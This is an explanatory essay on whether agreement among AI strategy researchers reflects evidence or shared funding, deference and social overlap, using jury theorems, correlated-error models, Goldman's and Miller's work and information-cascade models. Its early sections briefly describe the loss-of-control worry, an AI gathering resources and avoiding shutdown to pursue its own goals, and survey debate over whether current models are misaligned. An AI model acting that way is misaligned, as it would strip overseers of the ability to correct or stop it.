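# Deference, shared funding and overlapping communities as explanations for agreement on AI strategy

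## AI strategy, the people who work on it and what they are said to agree on

AI strategy is the study of what to expect from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and which actions by companies, governments, funders and researchers would make it go well. It is distinct from technical AI safety, the engineering work of building systems that do what their designers intend. The Future of Life Institute's *Governing AI* (2018), an early account for general readers, describes strategists as working on the social and political systems that shape AI research and leaving the engineering problems to others. At about the same time, the political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote a research agenda for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It divided the subject into the technical landscape (what AI can do and what it takes to build), the politics among firms and governments, and the question of what good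 governance would look like.

Most of AI strategy concerns three questions: how soon AI systems will be able to do most of the work that people do, how dangerous such systems would be, and what to do about it, such as funding research, testing models, regulating companies or stopping AI development. Forecasts that answer the first question are called AI timelines. On the second, the worry that has dominated the field is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues resources and influence as means to its own goals and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. People's answers to these questions are related. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, a February 2026 poll of 59 people attending an invitation-only meeting, found that those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the danger of an AI takeover, while those who expected it later leaned towards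 spending less.

People who work on AI strategy tend to have similar views about it. Many have also been paid by the same funder, read the same few authors and worked for one another's organizations. How much weight others should give their agreement depends on how it came about.

### From a mailing list to a field

The circle was tiny at first. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces it to the Extropians, a techno-optimist mailing list of the 1990s whose members included Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at first to hasten artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* dates MIRI's turn towards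 the dangers to 2005. Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute the same year, and *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) reports that it had only three salaried researchers besides its director in the early period. LessWrong, the online forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place, grew out of a group blog that the institute helped to start in 2006.

The people who warned about AGI and the people who set out to build it knew each other from the beginning. In 2010, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor. A few months later Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, spoke at the Oxford institute's first conference on AI, where guests could read an early manuscript of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The book came out in 2014 and brought the subject to a much larger audience.

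In 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute for research on AI risk. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, added $1,186,000 to the same programme that August, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money. On timing, GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the published rationale, said only that systems with human-level performance on many cognitive tasks seemed plausible "sometime this century".

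Open Philanthropy had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to do the most good, and soon became the field's main grantmaker. Campos and Schiff think the field's outlook changed in these years as well as its scale. MIRI's circle, which thought the technical problem was nearly intractable and expected AI to improve in a sudden leap, lost influence to people who expected gradual progress and thought safety research could keep up.

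ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Within months the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States followed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes loss of control as a fringe concern that became a mainstream political priority in under three years. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It expected to direct about $1 billion to AI work in 2026, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Its statements about when transformative AI might arrive have changed a lot since 2015. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*,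 Coefficient Giving writes that transformative AI "may arrive soon, and the world isn't ready for it".

Four kinds of organization now make up the field. The best-known funder is Coefficient Giving. Nonprofits and think tanks do much of the research. METR measures what new models can do, Redwood Research and Apollo Research study how models might misbehave, and Forethought writes about broad strategic questions. Another programme, MATS, trains newcomers. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have their own safety teams. Government institutes are the newest, and their remits differ. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), South Korea's institute covers loss of control, while the American one, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concentrates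 on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

### The claims said to be agreed

Nobody has written a creed that the whole field signs. The nearest thing to one is a slogan that Joe Carlsmith remembers from 2019, when he joined a team at Open Philanthropy that investigated the beliefs behind its AI grants. The hypotheses, as Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls them, were "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The February 2026 survey, together with the memos that attendees wrote for the meeting, allows a fuller list:

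1. *AI that could transform the economy may arrive within years.* The median respondent gave even odds by 2033 that AI will be able to do more than 90% of the jobs of 2025 better and more cheaply than people. Nearly three quarters put that date at 2035 or earlier.
2. *Loss of control is a serious risk.* The median estimate of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, though the question covered all causes and not AI alone.
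3. *Testing frontier models is a leading remedy, and voluntary testing falls short.* The memos treated evaluations and company safety policies as necessary but insufficient, and asked for independent oversight.
4. *The field is short of people more than of money.* Hence the training programmes, and the hunt for experienced staff who could found new organizations.
5. *AI that obeys its owners is dangerous too, because a small group could use it to seize power.* This drew the strongest agreement about resources: 43 of the 59 wanted more effort on it.

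How widely people share these claims depends a good deal on how strongly the claims are worded. The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* found only "weak plausibility" for most of the steps that a loss-of-control scenario requires, but still concluded that the uncertainty justifies sustained study. Someone can accept that conclusion and think catastrophe quite unlikely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 78% of the AI experts it surveyed thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the standard argument that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. So most of these experts did not get their concern from that argument, at least not under its usual name. They may have reached it by a separate route, or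 they may have picked up the conclusion without the reasoning.

People at the meeting expected human-level AI sooner than the wider profession did. A 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues gave a median date of 2047, fourteen years later than the meeting's. This gap exaggerates the difference in views, because the definitions of human-level AI differ and AI has improved very fast since the survey. But at least part of the gap very likely comes from who attended the meeting.

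The testing claim has produced the most practical results. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy counts the government institutes, the European Union's draft code of practice, company safety policies and export controls on chips among the field's concrete gains. He credits dozens of people who worked on them for years, mostly out of public view, and adds that writings on AI risk had influenced many of these people long before.

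### Where they part ways

Between March 2023 and February 2024, an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts large questions about the field and told them to answer from their own picture of the world rather than other people's opinions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which reports the interviews, describes the field as "more split on many important questions" than an outsider might guess. Seven experts accepted the story of takeover by a misaligned AI to some degree, two rejected it, and the rest did not address it clearly enough to count. They agreed on very little about what mistakes the movement had made, though "not enough independent thought" was among the common answers. The interviewer had sought diverse opinions and could get nobody from MIRI, so the proportions mean little, but these limits give less reason to doubt that the splits exist.

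The most visible disagreement is over whether to pause AI development. *aog's Shortform* describes two influential scenes. One, around MIRI, LessWrong and the campaign group PauseAI, rates the odds of catastrophe as high and wants to pause or stop development. The other, around Redwood, METR, Anthropic and the Berkeley research centre Constellation, works on making current kinds of AI systems safe. When the 2023 letter called for a six-month pause, Yudkowsky replied that this was not enough and that the world should shut the whole thing down. Some interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* considered advocacy for a pause one of the movement's mistakes. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said that they would favour a slower pace but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026),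 which reports the exchange, predicts that a survey asking American and Chinese experts about the risks and their remedies would currently find no clear majority.

A second disagreement is about whether to work at a frontier lab at all. Justen sets out the case for a cautious lab, which is that it can do safety research that requires the newest models, set standards that rivals feel pressure to match, and raise the alarm if something goes wrong. Campos and Schiff give the counterargument that OpenAI and Anthropic have done more than anyone to speed up the technology they warn about, and that their safety research does not make up for it. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports a related fear of "safetywashing", in which companies use the work of safety advocates as cover while they continue development. Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) describes how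 some prominent safety researchers had openly broken with Anthropic by November 2026.

Estimates of the size of the risk in the February 2026 survey ranged from 5% to 95%, with nine people at 70% or above. The people at 5% and 95% would both call the risk serious, but they probably do not hold the same belief about it. Part of the spread comes from the wording, since some respondents did not count a future as disempowerment if human values still guided it, but the memos also show a real dispute. Some attendees thought researchers had already substantially reduced worrying behaviour in recent models, while others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would be deadly at higher levels of ability. They also disagreed on whether handing safety research to AI systems is a plan or merely a hope.

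These disagreements are all among people who accept that the subject is urgent. Many others who think about AI professionally do not accept this, or not in this form. Researchers on bias and fairness have long objected that speculation about catastrophe draws attention from present harms. Accelerationists want AI to advance faster and with less regulation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton call AI transformative but "normal", as electricity was. The alleged consensus belongs to one community, which is most concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and London.

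### A finding, or a product of who was hired, funded and read?

There is a good case that people agree because of the evidence about AI progress, which has been public for years and has mostly pointed the same way. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, spent most of his time there on global health and at first doubted that his colleagues' AI work was as important as they thought. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he concedes that people with short timelines had predicted events much more accurately than he had. He says the measurements changed his mind, but he was also working among people who already held the view, so it is hard to separate the influence of the evidence from that of his colleagues.

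A commenter on the February survey objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their fit with one cluster of ideas, told them to read memos by some of its most central figures, polled them, and presented the result as what leaders in the field agree on. The commenter guessed that the cluster accounted for about 30% of thinking about AI safety. An organiser agreed that this had a real effect but thought it was smaller than the commenter suggested, because attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent and many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading any. Neither side had full data on who read which memos and when, so they couldn't settle the question. Another commenter named five other clusters (MIRI, PauseAI, academic machine learning, Anthropic, and a loose group concerned with social and political dynamics), and an attendee thought about half of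 them were decently represented.

Selection of this kind would explain which questions people agree on as well as how much they agree. People who think AI risk is small or remote seldom make a career of working on it, so those who do will agree that it is large and near, whether or not that is true. They were not selected in this way for their views on pausing AI development or on Anthropic, and they disagree about both.

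People with different complaints also suspect that the field is a monoculture, whose members agree because of shared selection, funding or authority. Critics outside the community suspect it of too much alarm. Yudkowsky (2025) makes the opposite complaint in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, arguing that Open Philanthropy and its allies held badly mistaken views on timelines and the odds of ruin, and that these views "were in control of funding". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* warns of a bubble in which groupthink is mistaken for truth, and discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving.

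Four mechanisms recur in these complaints. The first is deference, in which people adopt a view because someone they respect holds it, without assessing the reasons themselves. Funding may also produce agreement if a dominant grantmaker prefers applicants who share its outlook and applicants learn what that outlook is. The third mechanism is social overlap. Colleagues who are also friends, housemates and partners hear the same opinion both at work and outside it, and may mistake the repetition for confirmation. Finally, staff move between the funder, the nonprofits, the labs and the government institutes and bring their assumptions with them, so four institutions may seem to have reached a view independently when it began in one of them.

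## When agreement is evidence

If four institutions had reached a view separately, their agreement would be strong evidence for it. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic account of how strong in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Under the competence condition, each voter has the same probability p of choosing the correct answer, and p is greater than one half. Under the independence condition, given the correct answer, knowing how some people voted doesn't help predict how the others will. When both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows.

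If p, each voter's chance of being right, is 70%, a majority of five voters is right 84% of the time and a majority of 25 is right 98% of the time. If p is below 50%, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. At 40%, a majority of 25 is right about 15% of the time, so it would be better to ask one person. Nobody can look up p for a question without precedent, such as when AI will be able to do most human work, and people who forecast ordinary events well may not be good at that one.

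### From votes to odds

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, give a formula that an outsider can use to work out how likely a claim is from a group's votes. It is easiest to use in odds. Each person who supports the claim multiplies the odds in its favour by p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a person judges correctly, and each opponent divides them by the same factor. If p is 70%, the factor is 7/3, so five independent sources who agree should move someone from even odds to (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of nearly 99%. If four of the five merely copied the first, the vote count is the same, but the copies add no evidence and the odds stay at 7 to 3, or 70%.

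If each person independently has a 70% chance of being right, the strength of the evidence depends only on the margin, not on the size of the group. A split of 53 to 47 among a hundred people would then be worth as much as unanimous agreement among six, with odds of about 161 to 1. Few people would trust a near tie that much, and with good reason. So close a split would hardly ever happen if the assumptions were right, so seeing one is a sign that they are wrong.

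The two conditions are also in tension, which Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) call fundamental in *Jury Theorems*. Dietrich (2008) had already argued that no single notion of probability justifies both conditions at once. In practice, people in any specialised field become competent by learning the same methods from the same teachers, which also makes them likely to make the same mistakes.

### How many voices a group is worth

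Most groups fall somewhere between five independent judges and one judge with four copyists. For estimates of a quantity, such as the year AI will reach some milestone, a short derivation shows where a group falls between these two cases.

Suppose that n people each make an estimate. Their errors are zero on average and all have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation r, which lies between 0 and 1. The variance of the group's average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n²:

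[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of m fully independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of voices, the number of independent judgments that would carry as much information as the group does:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation r | 5 people | 20 people | 100 people | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
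| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Twenty people whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.3 provide about as much evidence as three independent people, and adding more people like them could never raise that number above about 3.3. If r is the correlation and σ² is the variance of each person's error, that error has a shared part with variance rσ² and a private part with variance (1 − r)σ². Averaging cancels the private parts, but the shared part remains however many people join. A twenty-first member of this group would add the equivalent of about 0.015 independent people, while an equally accurate outsider whose errors were unrelated to the group's would add one.

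The formula holds only if everyone is equally accurate and the average gives everyone equal weight. If some pairs are more correlated than others, the average correlation can replace r. But the ceiling is then no longer fixed, because adding people from an unconnected circle lowers the average correlation.

Nobody can work out r from how closely a group agrees, because r is a correlation between errors, and knowing the errors requires knowing the answer. The spread of the estimates reflects only the part of each error that the group doesn't share. Suppose a group's forecasts for some AI milestone have a standard deviation of two years. The forecasters may be independent and typically off by two years (σ = 2, r = 0), or they may be typically off by ten years and share nearly all of the error (σ = 10, r = 0.96).

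Yes-or-no judgments raise the same difficulty, because competent people often agree simply by being right. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, gives the example of two students who each answer correctly five times in six. They must agree at least two thirds of the time, and if they work independently they will agree 72% of the time. To find out whether their errors are connected, one would need their answers to many questions with known answers, to see whether one student is more likely than usual to be right when the other is. The largest questions about AI, such as whether people will keep control of it, do not have known answers yet.

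### Shared evidence, influence and selection

People's errors can be correlated because they looked at the same evidence, they influenced one another, or their views determined who joined the group. An outsider should correct for each of these causes differently.

Dietrich and List modeled juries whose members share evidence. Condorcet's model fits a jury in which each member saw the crime from a different place. In a real trial, all the jurors see the same exhibits, and these can mislead them. For example, the wind might have blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. So in Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects what evidence turns up, and the jurors respond only to that evidence. A juror is competent if they have a better-than-even chance of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would, where an ideal observer draws the best possible conclusion from the evidence without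 knowing the truth. The jurors' votes are independent given the evidence, but not given the truth. If you know that a defendant is guilty and see ten jurors vote to acquit, you should expect the eleventh to do the same, because the evidence is probably misleading.

Adding jurors reduces mistakes in reading the evidence but doesn't make the evidence less misleading. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches, but can't exceed, the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Suppose the evidence points the right way 80% of the time, whether or not the defendant is guilty, and each juror reads it correctly 70% of the time. From even odds, one vote for guilt moves the odds to 1.6 to 1. Five unanimous votes move them to 3.8 to 1, and an unlimited number would move them to 4 to 1, or 80%. A court that required 95% certainty could never convict on such evidence, even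 if, in Dietrich and List's example, ten million jurors all voted guilty.

When people agree after studying the same evidence, their agreement is still a good sign of what that evidence supports, and a few careful readers are enough to establish that. After that, a new experiment or source of data adds more than any number of further readers. Much of the agreement about the pace of AI progress is probably like this, since nearly everyone in the field sees the same test results.

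The damage that influence does depends heavily on how strong it is. Suppose that each voter in a large group forms a judgment that is right 70% of the time but then, with probability q, drops it and copies a leader who is also right 70% of the time. When the leader is wrong, the share of the group that votes correctly is 0.7 × (1 − q). As long as q is below about 29%, this is more than half, so the majority is still right. Above that, a large group is right only when its leader is, which makes it no more reliable than one person. The effective-number formula underestimates the group's accuracy when deference is mild, because a yes-or-no vote comes out right as long as more than half the voters are right. Dietrich and List point out that in earlier models of opinion leaders and dominant schools of thought, too, correlation that is not too high slows the approach to certainty but does not lower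 the limit.

Selection can produce agreement without any contact between people. Suppose that a thousand people consider a claim independently, that each has a 70% chance of judging it correctly, and that those who believe it go to work on it while the rest do something else. The new field will have about 700 members if the claim is true and about 300 if it is false, but its members will be unanimous either way, so their unanimity is no evidence for the claim. The share of people who came to believe the claim after considering it would be informative, but hardly anyone counts those who rejected it. Weaker selection has a similar effect. If believers are ten times as likely to join as sceptics, 96% of the field will accept the claim if it is true and 81% if it is false, and most people would call either figure a consensus.

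### Does a follower's opinion count?

Philosophers have argued about the value of dependent opinions mainly in response to Alvin Goldman. In *Experts* (2001), Goldman asks how a novice who cannot judge the technical arguments should choose between two experts who disagree. Siding with the larger number of experts seems sensible unless one of the two is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Such followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but Goldman thinks their agreement adds no evidence for the guru's view.

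The proof uses likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of some evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false, and one multiplies one's odds by it. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe the claim H. The ratio for their two opinions together is

[P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

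where Y's probabilities are for cases in which X already believes H. The left-hand bracket is the value of X's opinion alone. If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities in the right-hand bracket are 1, so the bracket equals 1 and the odds do not move. Y need not be a perfect follower for this to happen. Someone who adopts 80% of X's views, true and false alike, adds nothing either, since 0.8/0.8 is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement has value only if Y is more likely to go along with X when X is right than when X is wrong. If Y accepts 90% of X's true claims and 45% of the false ones, Y's agreement doubles the odds.

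Y can meet this condition by investigating the matter separately, or by listening to X's reasons and looking for objections that X missed. Y can fail it even if X and Y never copied each other, since both may have picked up the view from the same third person, which Goldman thinks is extremely common within a field. A small group of independent people can therefore outweigh a larger one. Goldman would not advise a novice to believe creationists over evolutionary biologists even if the creationists were more numerous.

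Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but rejects the general rule that dependent opinions are worthless, and argues that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Coady thinks the truth in Goldman's principle is best shown by economists' work on information cascades, in which people follow those before them and ignore their own evidence. The paper ends with a qualified defence of siding with the majority of experts.

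Jennifer Lackey raised another objection to the principle in 2013, which Barnett sets out and answers. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad checks the answer, or at least makes sure that Beth is good at logic, the dependence is what Lackey calls autonomous, and the agreement is some evidence that the answer is right. If Chad would have copied anybody, the belief is irrational, and we can dismiss it as the opinion of a bad judge without a special principle about dependence.

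Much of this is compatible with Goldman, who already counts a follower who looks for objections as partly independent. In figures that Barnett uses, Beth is right five times in six, and Chad catches half of her mistakes and never spoils a correct answer. Beth's answer alone justifies 83% confidence, and Chad's agreement raises that to 91%. Agreement from a fully independent student as good as Beth would have raised it to 96%.

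If Chad adopts Beth's exam answer after looking only into her ability, the valuable evidence is his good opinion of her. Barnett observes that this opinion would be just as valuable if Chad fell ill and missed the exam. Similarly, someone who adopts a respected researcher's AI timelines after studying that researcher's record has supplied evidence about the researcher and should not count as another forecaster.

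Lackey also denies that the weight of an opinion depends on how independent it is, but Barnett has a good counterexample. Dawn can tell the sex of a chicken from its head movements, and millions of other people can tell it from the way the chicken struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn judges a chicken to be female and the millions judge it to be male, each judgment is equally likely to be right. The millions' numbers don't matter because anyone who knew about their shared method could have predicted that they would all agree. Irrationality and copying don't explain it, since the millions are rational and competent and may never have met. Barnett uses this idea to define complete dependence: one opinion depends completely on a second if an observer, given the second, could have been certain of the first in advance.

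Agreement between two people can be stronger evidence than it would be if they were independent. People who look for chances to disagree, or whose weak subjects do not overlap, seldom make the same mistake, so when they agree they are very probably right. This is a reason to take notice when a habitual critic of a field concedes one of its claims.

### Miller's conditions and a hard case

Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that someone who cannot check a claim may infer that it is true from experts' agreement only if knowledge is the best explanation of that agreement, rather than luck, a shared bias or a decision to present a united front. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists concealed serious disagreements about safe radiation doses by signing a joint report, partly because they worried that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject.

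Miller finds Goldman's condition unsatisfactory because people who divide up the work and criticise each other's results often do better than isolated ones, even though they depend on each other. But even a large and varied group can agree on something false, since different biases can lead its members to the same conclusion. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the rival theory that bacteria caused them. Accepted physiology suggested that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. And drug companies had little reason to support the bacterial theory, since it meant that one course of antibiotics would replace years of patented antacids.

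Miller proposes three conditions, each of which a consensus can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Social calibration.* The people who agree mean the same thing and use the same standards of evidence. A 1994 United Nations conference on population probably failed here, because delegates endorsed terms such as "reproductive rights" that they interpreted differently.
- *Apparent consilience of evidence.* Several different kinds of evidence seem to support the view, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
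- *Social diversity.* The people who agree differ in background, interests and sources of money.

Miller uses a thought experiment to argue that the last condition is needed even when the evidence is varied. In it, epidemiologists and chemists, using quite different methods, all find that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and it then emerges that tobacco companies paid for all the studies. The evidence is as varied as before, but the money now explains the agreement better than knowledge does. The worry about funding is realistic. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug company sponsors.

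Suppose that the members of a small field read the same authors, depend on the same donor and joined because they found one claim convincing, and that this claim is true. The field may do well on calibration, since people who learned from the same books tend to use words the same way, although even they may mean different things by a "serious" risk. Consilience is harder to judge, because the members may cite several kinds of evidence, but if the same few people decided which studies to run and how to interpret them, the studies agree partly because of those choices. The field plainly fails on diversity, so its consensus is not knowledge-based, even though it is correct.

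Miller accepts that when a consensus fails the conditions, the agreement adds no support to the claim, though the claim may still be true and the people who hold it may still have compelling reasons. Miller compares a belief that is true by luck to reading the right time from a broken watch. Some small fields would be right only by luck, while others noticed something important before anyone else did. An outsider can't tell them apart by counting members and has to look at their reasons.

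This seems right, but it puts new ideas at a disadvantage, because nearly every new field starts small and self-selected. In 1984 the scientists who thought that bacteria caused ulcers were a low-status minority, and the consensus against them was larger and probably more diverse. An outsider could reasonably have given their agreement little weight, but would have been wrong to look no further. One of them, Barry Marshall, swallowed the bacteria, fell ill and took antibiotics to cure himself. Other scientists could assess that evidence without considering who belonged to Marshall's circle or how they had joined it.

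When all forty members of a field make the same prediction for the same reasons and it comes true, this counts as one correct prediction, not forty. Suppose an outsider cannot decide whether the field is right 90% of the time on questions like this one or does no better than a coin toss. The correct prediction multiplies the odds that the field is reliable by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Five correct predictions on unrelated questions would multiply those odds by about nineteen.

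## Deference to a few thinkers

Deference, or taking a view on trust, is common and often sensible, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice about a minor ailment. It misleads outsiders when people repeat someone else's view, such as a predicted date for human-level AI, without saying where they got it.

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that everything the effective altruism community knew about timelines came from perhaps ten people, and that everyone else treated one another's figures as independent. This would make them too confident, and they might come to think the question was settled because they kept hearing the same answer. One commenter on the post remembered more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI would soon pass a certain threshold. When the commenter asked why, they said that smart people they trusted had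 told them so. A couple of those people in turn cited other smart people and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The group had therefore supplied roughly one independent opinion, although the forecast did come true about a year later.

### Independent impressions and overall beliefs

*Independent impressions* (MichaelA, 2021) distinguishes two things people may mean when they say what they think. An independent impression is what a person would believe without considering what other people believe or how trustworthy they are. It can draw on other people's reasons, but not on the fact that they hold the view. An overall belief takes that fact into account too. For example, a forecaster might think, from the arguments alone, that human-level AI will arrive in 2045, but settle on 2037 after noticing that several people with more expertise say 2032. The forecaster's independent impression is 2045, and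 their overall belief is 2037.

The distinction is older than most of the field. EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces it to a comment on Overcoming Bias, the group blog from which LessWrong grew, and credits Yudkowsky with suggesting the name. When two LessWrong writers recommended the practice in 2009, the economist Robin Hanson asked how to tell an impression from a belief. If one person has just looked something up in an encyclopedia and another vaguely remembers doing so long ago, it isn't obvious which one has an impression and which a belief.

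Technical arguments make deference even harder to recognize. A commenter on Clarke's post pointed out that someone who hears "AI is N years away because of XYZ" may feel persuaded by XYZ when they are really trusting the speaker. The speaker may also not know the counterarguments, or may not mention them.

When people report only their overall beliefs, others count the same opinion several times. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, gives an example with three equally good judges. Adam's own impression is that a claim is 80% likely, while Beatrice and Charlie each put it at 40%. The average is 53%. Suppose Beatrice hears Adam's figure, splits the difference and then reports only her overall belief of 60%. Charlie averages Adam's 80%, Beatrice's 60% and his own 40%, and also gets 60%. He has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times, once directly and half through Beatrice.

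The error gets worse as more people join. Suppose seven more people arrive one at a time, each with an impression of 40%, and each averages this with every figure reported so far. All seven report 60%. Adam's impression makes up half of every later person's overall belief. The average of the ten reports is 62%, but the average of the ten impressions is 44%. If the impressions were independent and equally accurate, the average of the ten reports would be only as reliable as the average of 2.9 separate judgments, and adding more people could never raise that number above about 3.5. Someone who knew who had listened to whom could work out the original impressions, but outsiders seldom know that.

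A person can also defer to an opinion that already reflects their own. *EA Concepts*, a draft explainer for the effective altruism community, gives an example in which Aaron tells Max he thinks there is a 60% chance of rain. Max had thought 80%, and moves to 70%. When Aaron asks what Max thinks, Max says 70%, so Aaron moves only to 65%. If Max had given his initial impression of 80%, both would have ended at 70%.

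The remedy is for people to say whether they are reporting their impression or their overall belief. Lewis thinks impressions are usually more useful to publish, because other people can combine them with their own, and that overall beliefs are mostly for private use. MichaelA tries to keep track of both and acts on the overall belief. Several commenters doubted that anyone can keep the two separate for long, because people who adopt others' conclusions for practical purposes gradually start to find them convincing.

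### Information cascades

In an information cascade, each new person's own impression has no effect on the view they express, whereas in the example of Adam and Beatrice it still has a little. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this can happen even when everyone reasons correctly.

In their model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is as likely to be worthwhile as not. Each person has a private piece of evidence, or signal, that points the right way with some fixed probability, and can see earlier people's decisions but not their signals. Suppose signals are right two times in three, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own signal.

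1. The first person has nothing else to go on and follows their signal, so everyone can infer what it was.
2. If the second person's signal agrees with the first person's choice, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and they follow their own. In both cases their choice reveals their signal.
3. Suppose that the first two people both adopted. The third person now knows of two signals in favour, which outweigh a single signal against, and so adopts whatever their own signal says. This starts a cascade, because the third choice tells later people nothing.
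4. The fourth person realises this, is in the same position as the third, and also adopts. So does everyone after them.

The first two people are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they disagree, their signals cancel out, and the third person is in the same position as the first. Cascades are therefore four times as likely to be right as wrong, so one in five is wrong, however many people join it. After ten people have chosen, the probability that a cascade has started is over 98%.

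In the paper's own version, people who find the evidence balanced toss a coin. This makes the second person's choice less informative, and the share of wrong cascades rises to two in seven, or 29%. A person who ignored everyone else would be wrong 33% of the time, so the crowd does only slightly better than one person alone. If 101 people each voted using only their own signal, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

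An outsider who knows that a hundred people are in a cascade of the first kind should give odds of 4 to 1 that they are right, the same odds as if two people had agreed independently. Nobody in the cascade makes a mistake by following, since each person is more likely to be right that way than by relying on their own signal, but the people after them lose the benefit of that signal.

An unusually good judge can make this worse by speaking first. If the first person's signal is even slightly more accurate than everyone else's, the second person always defers, and everyone who follows relies on that one signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that everyone from the third person on would be better off if the first person's signal were slightly less accurate than the rest, because the second person would then use their own signal too. In a field where the most respected expert tends to publish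 first, that expert's skill may therefore reduce how much others contribute.

Because cascades rest on little evidence, new evidence can easily overturn them. In the coin-tossing version, a public announcement weaker than one person's private signal is enough to make people consult their own signals again, even if millions have already joined. When signals are right 75% of the time, 81% of cascades settle on the right answer. This rises to 86% with an average of one public announcement per thousand people, and to 98% with ten. So when a whole community quickly changes its mind after modest news, its earlier agreement may have been a cascade.

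Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in a laboratory in 1997. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held one marked *a* and two marked *b*. They chose an urn at random, and six students took turns to look privately at one ball from it and then publicly guess which urn it was. Students were paid for each correct guess. Cascades formed in a little over 70% of the rounds in which the early guesses made one possible. Some of these cascades led students to guess the wrong urn, because the first few students happened to see unrepresentative balls.

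Later work suggests that people in laboratories follow others too little. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 such experiments and found that when following others was the better choice, participants failed to do so more often than not. The average participant went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) dispute those estimates in a comment on the paper. If people really are this reluctant to follow others, groups benefit, because people's choices continue to reveal their private signals for longer. But the students had no reason to think that the person before them was any better at the task than they were, whereas someone new to AI strategy may be following a famous author or a possible employer.

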